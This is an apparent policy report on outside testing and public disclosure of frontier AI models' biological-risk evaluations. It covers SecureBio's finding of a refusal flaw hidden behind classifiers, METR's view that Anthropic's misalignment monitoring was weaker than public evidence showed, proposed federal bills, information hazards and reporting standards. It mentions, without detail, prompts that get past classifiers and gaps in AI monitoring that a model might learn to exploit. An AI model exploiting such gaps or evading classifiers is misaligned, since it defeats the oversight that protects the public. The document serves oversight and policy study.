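| December 2 | SecureBio publishes its findings |

The flaw that SecureBio found and OpenAI corrected before launch was in the model's trained refusals, the layer of protection behind the classifiers. In the versions with full safeguards, the classifiers blocked the requests that the model failed to refuse, so an evaluator with only a customer's access would have recorded a perfect score and missed the flaw. The flaw mattered because attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and labs sometimes switch them off for trusted users.

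The assessment also partly checked OpenAI's view of the model's abilities. SecureBio found no clear overall improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The new model scored about three percentage points higher on virology questions but lower on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialized knowledge. The railfree version was strong at rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them, and sometimes beat the published results.

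SecureBio's findings are consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate the model High rather than Critical for biology. They don't show that the rating is correct, because SecureBio did not measure what people could achieve in a laboratory.

Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have found the flaw without help, but the case shows that outside testing can be fast enough to change a model before launch. However, OpenAI chose to invite SecureBio and to act on its findings, and a lab with something to hide could decline to do either. People deciding at launch whether to rely on the new model also did not have SecureBio's account.

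### What METR saw behind the redactions

Outsiders can also check a lab by reading its evidence. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, so the review was not about biology. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

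METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It attributed this mainly to the models' still-limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, but someone who read only the public report could not have reached the same view. This is direct evidence that redaction can change how strong a lab's case looks.

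The problem could easily be worse in biology, where labs have stronger reasons to withhold details. For example, a vetted outsider could read the unpublished findings from OpenAI's expert exercise with GPT-6.2 and say whether the published verdict was fair, without revealing dangerous details.

METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. An outside reviewer can more easily show that a lab's evidence is weak than that a model is safe, so a favorable review deserves less weight than a critical one.

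### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would write many of these checks into federal law. Six sponsors, three from each party, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The House referred it to two committees, and it had gone no further by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

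The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass this year. Semafor reported in September that only a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting, had a chance before 2027. Cruz said that bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

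The bill's duties grow with the size of the company:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
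| Very large frontier | Over the same period, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The transparency report must include information on "each assessment of catastrophic risk" the company carried out under its framework, and the results. California requires only summaries. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because another clause of the bill calls the same contents "summaries", so a company could argue that a brief account is enough.

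The bill also differs from California's law in how it handles redaction. A developer could remove passages to protect trade secrets, its safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but would have to explain why. It would also have to send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could then tell whether the developer had removed dangerous instructions or an embarrassing score. In California, the company keeps the full version and officials see it only if they ask.

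A developer could delay publication if it released a model only under confidentiality obligations, for security or national security reasons. The Under Secretary would still get the report by the time the confidential release began. This exception would suit a lab that wanted to give vaccine researchers or government scientists early access to a dangerous model. But the bill sets no time limit on the delay, so the developer could withhold the model's biological results from the public for as long as the restricted release continued.

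Each year, the auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, and would have access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. A developer with a weak framework could pass every year, because the auditor would check its conduct only against that framework.

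The licensed verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. At least every six months, they would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. They would have to disclose any limits on what the company let them see. The company would publish a redacted version, and officials who thought the redactions went too far could ask the Under Secretary to review them.

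This arrangement would cover biological findings made after a release, which California's law largely doesn't cover. A verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report if it decided that new information or an emerging capability had undermined an earlier favorable assessment. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

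The developer must respond to a verifier's recommendations in writing within 14 days, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The Under Secretary receives both. The procedure does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The developer could propose weak measures, receive a critical opinion and proceed anyway, unless the Secretary issued an emergency order or later regulations required more.

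The standard would also be hard for verifiers to apply. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A virologist can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but has no special ability to compare that danger with the value of faster drug discovery.

Congress would also rely on training computation, as California does. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so officials could not extend the rules to cover capable models trained with less computation.

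The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists the California, New York and Illinois acts among the laws the bill would override. A state might argue that its existing law imposes nothing "new", but it could not add a requirement to publish a model's biological class, because the disclosure clause expressly covers the results and thresholds of catastrophic risk tests.

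Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, welcomes uniform national standards in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. States would keep some power. Their attorneys general could sign up to receive reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. They could also still use general laws, such as the Unfair Competition Law that Bonta cites against OpenAI.

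### Who must be told, and who can stop a release

Three other federal proposals make different choices about disclosure and about the power to block a model.

| Proposal | What it would disclose | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Assessment results to the public, with redactions; unredacted copies to the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
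| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Data, weights, architecture and other details to an Energy Department program | The law itself bars deployment until the developer has made the disclosure |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators' findings of imminent risk to the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| Amodei's outline | Risk assessments, with outside testing and access for embedded evaluators | The government, which could block risky training |

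A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give officials the most information, "essentially all information about the system and how it was created", according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, supports the bill but regrets that it doesn't cover models before training or during internal use. With the model's weights, officials could run their own biological tests instead of reading about the lab's. But holding the weights would also make them a prime target for theft by foreign intelligence services.

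Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October 2026, would require independent evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that this period would start when they completed their assessment, not when they first noticed the danger. Once told, the department could ask a judge to suspend the model's release or use.

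Anthropic had earlier proposed something stronger in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which called on developers to disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares that framework to aviation regulation, because the government could block or reverse deployments that failed testing. Under the October draft, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would cause. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the court would not also have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

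*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He said the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Anthropic has promised revisions, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's November outline puts more weight on controlling the pace of development.

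Whether a judge or an official decides would matter a great deal for a biological finding, because the evidence is often ambiguous. Anthropic's own chemists disagreed about how much Mythos 5.1 helped them. Under the company's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of mass casualties or enormous damage before it could stop anything.

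The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Except for constitutional claims, courts could review the matter only after a final order. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a model that could already give attackers serious help might qualify even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. This makes the power more useful in biology but also easier for a hostile administration to abuse.

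### Cost, delay and the supply of evaluators

The cost of outside checking is modest for the companies concerned. If a thorough annual audit cost $5 million, three years of audits would equal 1.5% of the $1 billion in development spending that makes a company "large" under the FRONTIER Act, and 0.15% for a company that has spent $10 billion. Start-ups below the $1 billion threshold would need neither an auditor nor a verifier.

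Delay is a better objection, but its strength depends on what the law requires before launch. SecureBio finished its work on GPT-6.2 Astra in 18 days, within the normal pre-release period. A controlled study of what novices can do in a laboratory would take far longer, so a short legal deadline would push evaluators toward benchmarks and computer tasks.

The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem by requiring verification on a set schedule instead of at each launch, so a lab could release a new model months before a verifier reported on it. The Under Secretary could order a special assessment when risks changed significantly, but the bill would not have required the test that exposed the flaw in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

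Qualified evaluators are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal by OpenAI and concluded that most of what would make the regime function "has yet to be built", and that much of the work would fall to policymakers. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand, apparently because its drafters expected similar trouble.

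If everyone used the full time allowed, the public would wait at least two years after the bill became law for the first verified assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules. Existing very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the department licensing the first one able to take the work, and the first report could follow six months after that.

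The shortage is worse in biology because labs and governments already rely on the same small pool of specialists, such as SecureBio. The FRONTIER Act would let a general auditing firm subcontract the biological work to such a specialist, but the specialist would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the firm. If the Commerce Department defined independence from the AI industry too strictly, it could exclude the groups with the most experience.

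Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees an advantage in licensing verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law, because verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes. But two verifiers with different methods could reach different conclusions about the same virology results. SecureBio's proposal for standard tests would help, provided evaluators could add their own.

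The evaluators' dependence on the labs is harder to remove. SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI let it, and METR saw the withheld examples only because Anthropic shared them. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's blunt review suggests that good evaluators can resist this pressure, but a system that relies on them to do so is fragile. The FRONTIER Act would help by giving auditors and verifiers a legal right to the records and systems they need.

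Money creates the same pressure, because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let developers choose and pay the people who check them. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told readers on X to expect "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers have a reason to be strict, since they could lose their license for approving inadequate safeguards. That threat matters more because the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

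A lab could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier. Congress could prevent this by having the Commerce Department assign a verifier to each lab. Fees could cover the cost, as they already do under the bill for the registration of large developers.

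## Could publishing a finding help someone build a weapon?

SB 53, the EU Code and the FRONTIER Act all let a developer leave some material out of what it publishes, partly because true information can be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this danger its usual name, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The definition is broad enough to include a burglar learning when a family will be away.

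Bostrom catalogued the harms that spreading true information can cause, but deliberately did not assess how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. A lab that calls a test result an information hazard therefore still has to show that publishing it would do more harm than good.

### Teaching a method and drawing attention

Bostrom classifies information hazards by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For example, knowing that a fission bomb is possible helps a country that can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a particularly potent idea or piece of data, even one already in print.

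Drawing attention to an approach can help an attacker choose a plan, even without any instructions. Someone with ten possible approaches and the resources to try one would gain a lot from learning which is the most promising.

Someone can learn a method from a transcript in which a model solves a technical problem. A statement that the model is far better at one kind of problem than at others suggests which approach to try, and OpenAI withheld the findings of its expert exercise with GPT-6.2 because of this concern. If a lab says only that a model is classified as High for biology, readers learn which model might help them but not what method to use.

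Revealing which model could help usually does the least harm, because anyone can try the leading labs' flagship models. A lab's own tests do show how much help a model would give if it didn't refuse, which customers can't easily discover. But only someone who can defeat the safeguards or steal the weights can get that help, so the hazard depends mostly on how well the safeguards work.

Users can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are downloadable. A finding about such a model is therefore more useful to an attacker, but also more urgent for health agencies and DNA suppliers.

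Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A lab would have a similar problem if it published reassuring classes and redacted alarming ones. Suppose it gave the class as High in its last six system cards and redacted it in the next. Readers would guess that the model had reached Critical, so the redaction would hide very little. A rule that every card must state the class avoids this, because no lab would have to decide whether to redact it.

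### The industry's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* turns these distinctions into guidelines. The Forum is an industry body, and the guidelines come from expert discussions and its member companies' early thinking. They sort the contents of a biological evaluation by who should see them:

- **Public:** the research question, the field of biology, the general type of test, the participants' expertise, the models tested, harmless example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. Public benchmark results belong here in full, as do overall risk levels such as "high" or "critical".
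- **Trusted networks:** fully specified threat scenarios, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and techniques for getting the best performance from the model. These networks include government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, details of its training data, and private datasets. Only the developer and others responsible for managing the risk, such as an evaluator or a national security agency, should see these.

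The Forum marks eight of its 18 items as dependent on the result. A model's name, for instance, is harmless in a study that finds nothing alarming, but attackers can use it to identify which model to target if the study finds an exploitable weakness. A weakness can also become safer to discuss, so the Forum suggests sharing it more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. SecureBio roughly followed this sequence with the flaw it found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

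The guidelines are harder to apply when a publicly available model has a serious unfixed weakness, because a lab could cite them either for naming the model or for withholding its name. In one passage, the Forum recommends naming any publicly available model, because outside security experts might help to solve the problem. In another, it advises against publishing which model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

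Some experts cited by the Forum want labs to be more open when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim and those details are less likely to help an attacker. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum says researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private. The public would then learn least about the most dangerous models. But the Forum says a lab could still publish the overall risk level, for example, so the industry's own guidelines give little support to hiding the class.

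The tiers also protect commercial interests. The Forum places custom-made benchmarks in the trusted tier partly because they are proprietary, and gives the same reason, among others, for keeping training data private. A lawmaker who borrowed the tiers would need to separate commercial reasons for secrecy from security reasons, because a company may have good reason to keep a test from rivals whether or not the test would help someone make a weapon.

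Many of the experts wanted labs to publish their techniques for improving a model's test performance, because other researchers need them to repeat the work. The Forum found too little consensus to put these techniques in the public tier, but suggested that a lab could publish the number of hours it spent or name general methods, such as giving the model tools.

### Sorting an invented report

Suppose a lab has tested a new model and written up eight findings for its own staff. The table describes them only by category and gives a rough judgment of each.

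| Finding | What the invented report contains | Likely hazard if published | Value to outside readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | The model has reached the lower class but not the upper one | Low | High |
| Overall benchmark score | 60% on a virology test | Low | Moderate |
| Size of uplift | 30% of participants completed a planning task with the model and 15% without it | Low to moderate | High |
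| Participants' background | Science graduates with no laboratory experience | Very low | High, because the uplift figure means little without it |
| Threat scenario | A small group seeking a known agent, with the agent and method named in full | Low in outline, high in full | Moderate in outline |
| Most-assisted step | The stage of the work at which the model helped most | Moderate to high | High for a few defenders, low for most people |
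| Transcripts | The model's complete answers | High | High for expert checkers, low for most people |
| Safeguard gaps | A type of prompt that gets past the classifiers | High until the lab fixes it | High once fixed |

The uplift figure could encourage an attacker, since the model doubled the success rate, or discourage one, since 70% of the people who had the model still failed. If every lab published uplift in the standard format that GovAI recommends, regulators could use the figures to compare models, but attackers could also use them to choose one. The extra risk would be modest if the most helpful model already led public rankings of general ability, and larger if a little-known model turned out to be unusually good at biology.

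The hardest decision is whether to publish which step the model helps with most. If the model mainly helps people get past checks on DNA orders, the companies that run those checks need to know. But publishing this would also show an attacker where to use the model and, by elimination, where to look for other help. The lab could tell the affected companies in confidence and publish something vaguer, such as that the model helped more with planning than with practical work. Most readers would lose little, since they can't strengthen the safeguards at that step.

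The conflict between hazard and value is sharpest for transcripts of a model's answers, because an expert often can't check a lab's interpretation without reading them. If the lab put them online, they could also end up in other models' training data. Showing them only to a few vetted reviewers keeps most of their value for checking, with far less risk.

Someone who sorts findings one at a time can miss what they reveal together. An attacker who knew the class, the most-assisted step and a working way past the classifiers would know which model to use, what for and how. Careless redaction can also give information away. If a lab lists five stages of work, gives results for four and blacks out the fifth, readers will know which stage worried it. The person making the redactions therefore has to read the whole document as an attacker would.

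SB 53, the EU Code and the FRONTIER Act don't list these eight findings by name. The next table applies their general wording to a large developer releasing a covered model.

| Finding | SB 53 (California law) | EU Code (voluntary) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Public in practice, though the act does not expressly require it | AI Office receives it; public summary only if necessary to manage the risk | Public, with an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department |
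| Overall score and size of uplift | Public summary, which could leave out the figures | AI Office receives the figures; public gets a high-level description if necessary | Public, though a developer might argue that a summary is enough |
| Participants' background | No specific requirement | AI Office receives any human baselines | Probably public in outline, as part of the assessment |
| Threat scenario and most-assisted step | Developer may redact for public safety | AI Office receives what it needs to understand the risk; developer may keep sensitive details out of the public summary | Developer may redact; Commerce Department receives the unredacted report |
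| Transcripts | No specific requirement | AI Office receives at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | No specific duty to publish; auditors could inspect them |
| Safeguard gaps | Developer may redact | AI Office receives a description of the safeguards; developer may redact the public summary | Developer may redact; Commerce Department receives the unredacted report |

None of the three texts would require a lab to publish a transcript or an unfixed safeguard gap. The argument that mandatory publication would give attackers a method is therefore weak against them, although it would matter if a future law required labs to publish their full methods.

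SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act allow developers to redact dangerous passages but do not require it, so a careless lab rushing to comply could publish something hazardous. A cautious or embarrassed lab could redact too much, which officials would be better placed to notice under the FRONTIER Act than under SB 53.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011 and 2012. Two teams had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people with known infections but did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted one to *Nature*.

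US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both drafts. The board advises the government on research that others could misuse. It could make recommendations but had no legal power to stop publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

In December 2011, the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board wanted the journals to remove the information needed to repeat the experiments because it thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. Authorized researchers would still receive the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The Frontier Model Forum's trusted tier is based on much the same idea.

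The recommendation lasted about three months. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva. The US government then asked the board to review revised drafts, which contained more information about how easily the viruses spread. In March, the board voted unanimously for full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 for the other. *Nature* published its paper online on May 2, and *Science* published the other later that year.

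The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. One of its members, Ken Berns, also gave a practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. The board had recommended sharing the details confidentially with people who needed them, but there was no good international system for doing that, and "no agency was willing to take it on".

An AI lab can easily redact a public report, but the people who need the missing parts must have a way to get them. The EU now has an office to receive such material and a secure channel for sending it. The United States has voluntary testing agreements, but the FRONTIER Act's system has not been put into practice. Neither arrangement automatically sends a warning to a vaccine maker or a DNA supplier in another country.

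The comparison fails partly because the bird flu drafts explained how to make the virus. That made them a data hazard, unlike a model's class. Leaked transcripts would be a closer match. The flu researchers had also created the danger they described, whereas an AI lab that tests a model finds an ability the model already has and would still have if the lab kept quiet.

Redaction also had a bigger downside in the flu case, because health officials hoped to use the findings to monitor birds for dangerous mutations and could hardly do so without knowing which mutations to look for. Most outside readers of an AI report can use the class, the score and the limitations without seeing the dangerous answers. An AI lab can also often tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, whereas a journal can't withdraw a method once people have read it.

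The scale is different too. The board spent months on two papers, while the leading labs release major models every few months. A special panel could not debate every system card for that long, so the labs need rules they can apply before each release.

US policy on flu research later shifted toward deciding which experiments to fund. Under a 2013 framework, health officials would fund certain H5N1 work only if, among other conditions, they expected its results to be shared broadly. Epstein notes that the federal rules, including the latest version from 2024, cover only research the government funds. AI labs pay for most of their own work, so a similar condition on grants would give officials little control over what the labs publish.

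### How Anthropic redacts its risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under rules it wrote itself. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it will aim to minimize redactions and gives four reasons for making them:

- to comply with the law or a contract, including export controls and national security rules
- to protect intellectual property, such as details of its training methods
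- to keep back information that someone could exploit to cause harm
- to protect people's privacy

The list is not exhaustive. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be "very high-level". A reader may therefore learn that a passage was removed for public safety without learning whether it concerned biology.

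Anthropic used a narrower test a year earlier. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) says the company removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Under the current policy, outside reviewers, when there are any, weigh commercial secrecy against public benefit. They see a nearly complete version and say publicly whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they matter to any disagreement with Anthropic's conclusions.

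Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if the report is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions, and if it covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Biological ability doesn't count toward the second condition, so Anthropic could redact the decisive evidence about a model that had reached CB-2 but not the research threshold without having to arrange a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company, can ask for a review even when these conditions aren't met. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report.

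Past redactions have ranged from single passages to whole sections. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that METR had read but Anthropic left out of the public version of an earlier report. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report lists one section only as "Appendix redacted", so readers can't tell what it covers.

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which also contained a disputed redaction, disclosed that the company's biological classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker.

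Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, which flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless raised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low.

Anthropic disclosed this serious safeguard gap after closing it, so an attacker could no longer use it. The company described the cause, the number of people involved and the results of its search. As this case shows, a lab can tell the public a good deal about a failure in its biological safeguards without explaining how to make anything dangerous.

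In the disputed redaction, Anthropic removed an entire incident. The company had given its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or over-redacted anything. The model's review rated the incident among the most informative about model alignment. It recommended publishing a more abstract account and concluded that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but left the incident out.

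The review was not independent, because the company's own model wrote it, but it gave the public a reason to question a decision that outsiders could not otherwise assess. The review also suggests that a lab can be more secretive about alignment than about biology, even though biological details are the usual example of an information hazard.

Anthropic withheld some other weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Withholding a weakness makes some sense when it is a gap in the monitoring of AI models, because a model trained on a description of the gap might learn to exploit it.

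METR saw the internal version of one section, on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. The company did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. They call their review relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on the internal report. The biological section would need a separate review by people who know the subject.

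### Evidence that could settle the question

Labs already have some of the relevant evidence in their records of blocked requests. If publishing a finding draws attackers to a model, attempts at biological misuse should rise afterward. But a system card usually appears on the same day as the model, so a lab can't tell whether people came because of the finding or because the model was new.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a better test case, because SecureBio published its findings about two weeks after the model's release. The flaw SecureBio found concerned evading DNA screening, so OpenAI could check whether requests for help with that became more common after publication. Other labs could check their own records for the same weeks to see whether any rise was part of a wider trend.

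Small numbers would make the answer uncertain. If a lab normally detects 20 serious attempts a month, chance alone would typically move that count by four or five, so a rise to 24 could easily be chance, while a rise to 40 would be hard to explain that way. Labs would also have no record of an attacker who read the findings and then used a downloaded model.

Investigations of real cases could fill part of that gap. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and assesses how AI changed its speed, scale and depth. To answer this section's question, investigators would also need to find out what led each person to the model. Finding a few attackers who had saved a system card or copied its list of tasks would be stronger evidence than a general rise in suspicious requests.

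Researchers could also test the documents directly by asking three groups of vetted volunteers to play the attacker with the same model. One group would get no report, one the public version and one the unredacted version. Biologists would then grade the plans without knowing which group had written each one. If the public version gave no advantage over having no report, the case for withholding it would be weak. If the unredacted version did give a large advantage, the redactions would be keeping useful information from attackers.

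The volunteers would need to include people with little training as well as specialists, who may already know where to look. The organizers would also have to keep the plans confidential, and perhaps some of the results.

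## How much do labs publish when no law requires it?

A duty to publish would change little if labs already told the public what it needs to know. Spring 2025 is the best period for judging whether they do, because anything labs published about their biological tests then was voluntary. President Trump had rescinded the federal reporting order in January, the EU's duties on developers did not begin until August, and SB 53 was still a bill.

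AI labs now commonly release the results of pre-deployment tests in a model card or system card, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The cards have also grown longer. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had six pages of assessment, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200, by the count of Workroom Productions (2026), a software-testing site. But length is a poor measure of disclosure, because the longer card includes subjects unrelated to biology, such as a psychologist's analysis of the model, and a long report can still leave out what a reader needs to interpret a score.

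### What a complete report would contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what such a report should include. Its first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat the test relates to, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
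| Construction and grading | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the grading criteria, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques for getting its best performance |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
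| Baseline | Human scores on the same test and who those people were, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The lab's conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting the results, and any notable disagreements |

Three lead authors wrote the standard by each expanding an earlier checklist for reading test reports, then merging their drafts. They asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments, and had five people score two real reports using a late draft to see whether their scores agreed. They changed or dropped criteria that reviewers considered potentially sensitive. The standard therefore already allows for many of the objections a lab might raise.

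A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. For a human baseline, for example, a lab gets half a point for giving the number of participants and their qualifications, and the full point if it also explains how it recruited them. The information has to be in the report itself, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere.

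Labs can leave out dangerous details without losing points if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. So a lab can't explain a low score simply by citing information hazards.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a lab could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. The first version also leaves out expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which matter a great deal to some decisions. Anthropic, for instance, relied mostly on human reviewers when it decided that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2.

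### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3 (April 16), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (May 22) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 27). They chose these three because the reports were among the most detailed available, so the results reflect the industry's better reporting. All three were published before the standard.

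Two analysts separately scored most of the tests. All three authors then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to comment. Only one analyst initially assessed Google's report. The authors had also helped write STREAM, so they were applying criteria they already believed in.

No report came close to meeting every criterion. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

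Reed and colleagues also looked at the best score any report achieved on each criterion. At least one report fully met the criterion in eight of 23 cases, and in another eight the best report met it only partly. (The total is 23 rather than 28 apparently because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.) Under STREAM's scoring system, a report that matched the best score on every criterion would earn 12 of 23 points, or about 52%.

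No lab met the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the lab's conclusion. Without that statement, readers can't tell how close a model came to the next class.

Some omissions would have been easy to fix. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google left out the human experts' scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out confidence intervals.

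Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. This comparison showed steady improvement, but leaving out expert scores made the results look less striking. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is biased in the model's favor because the experts took a harder version of that test.

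OpenAI's report shows how much a test's format can matter. In the report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test that asked for one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Anyone relying on OpenAI's figures would have missed this real increase in ability. This was hardly concealment, since OpenAI had disclosed which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

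### Promises and general openness

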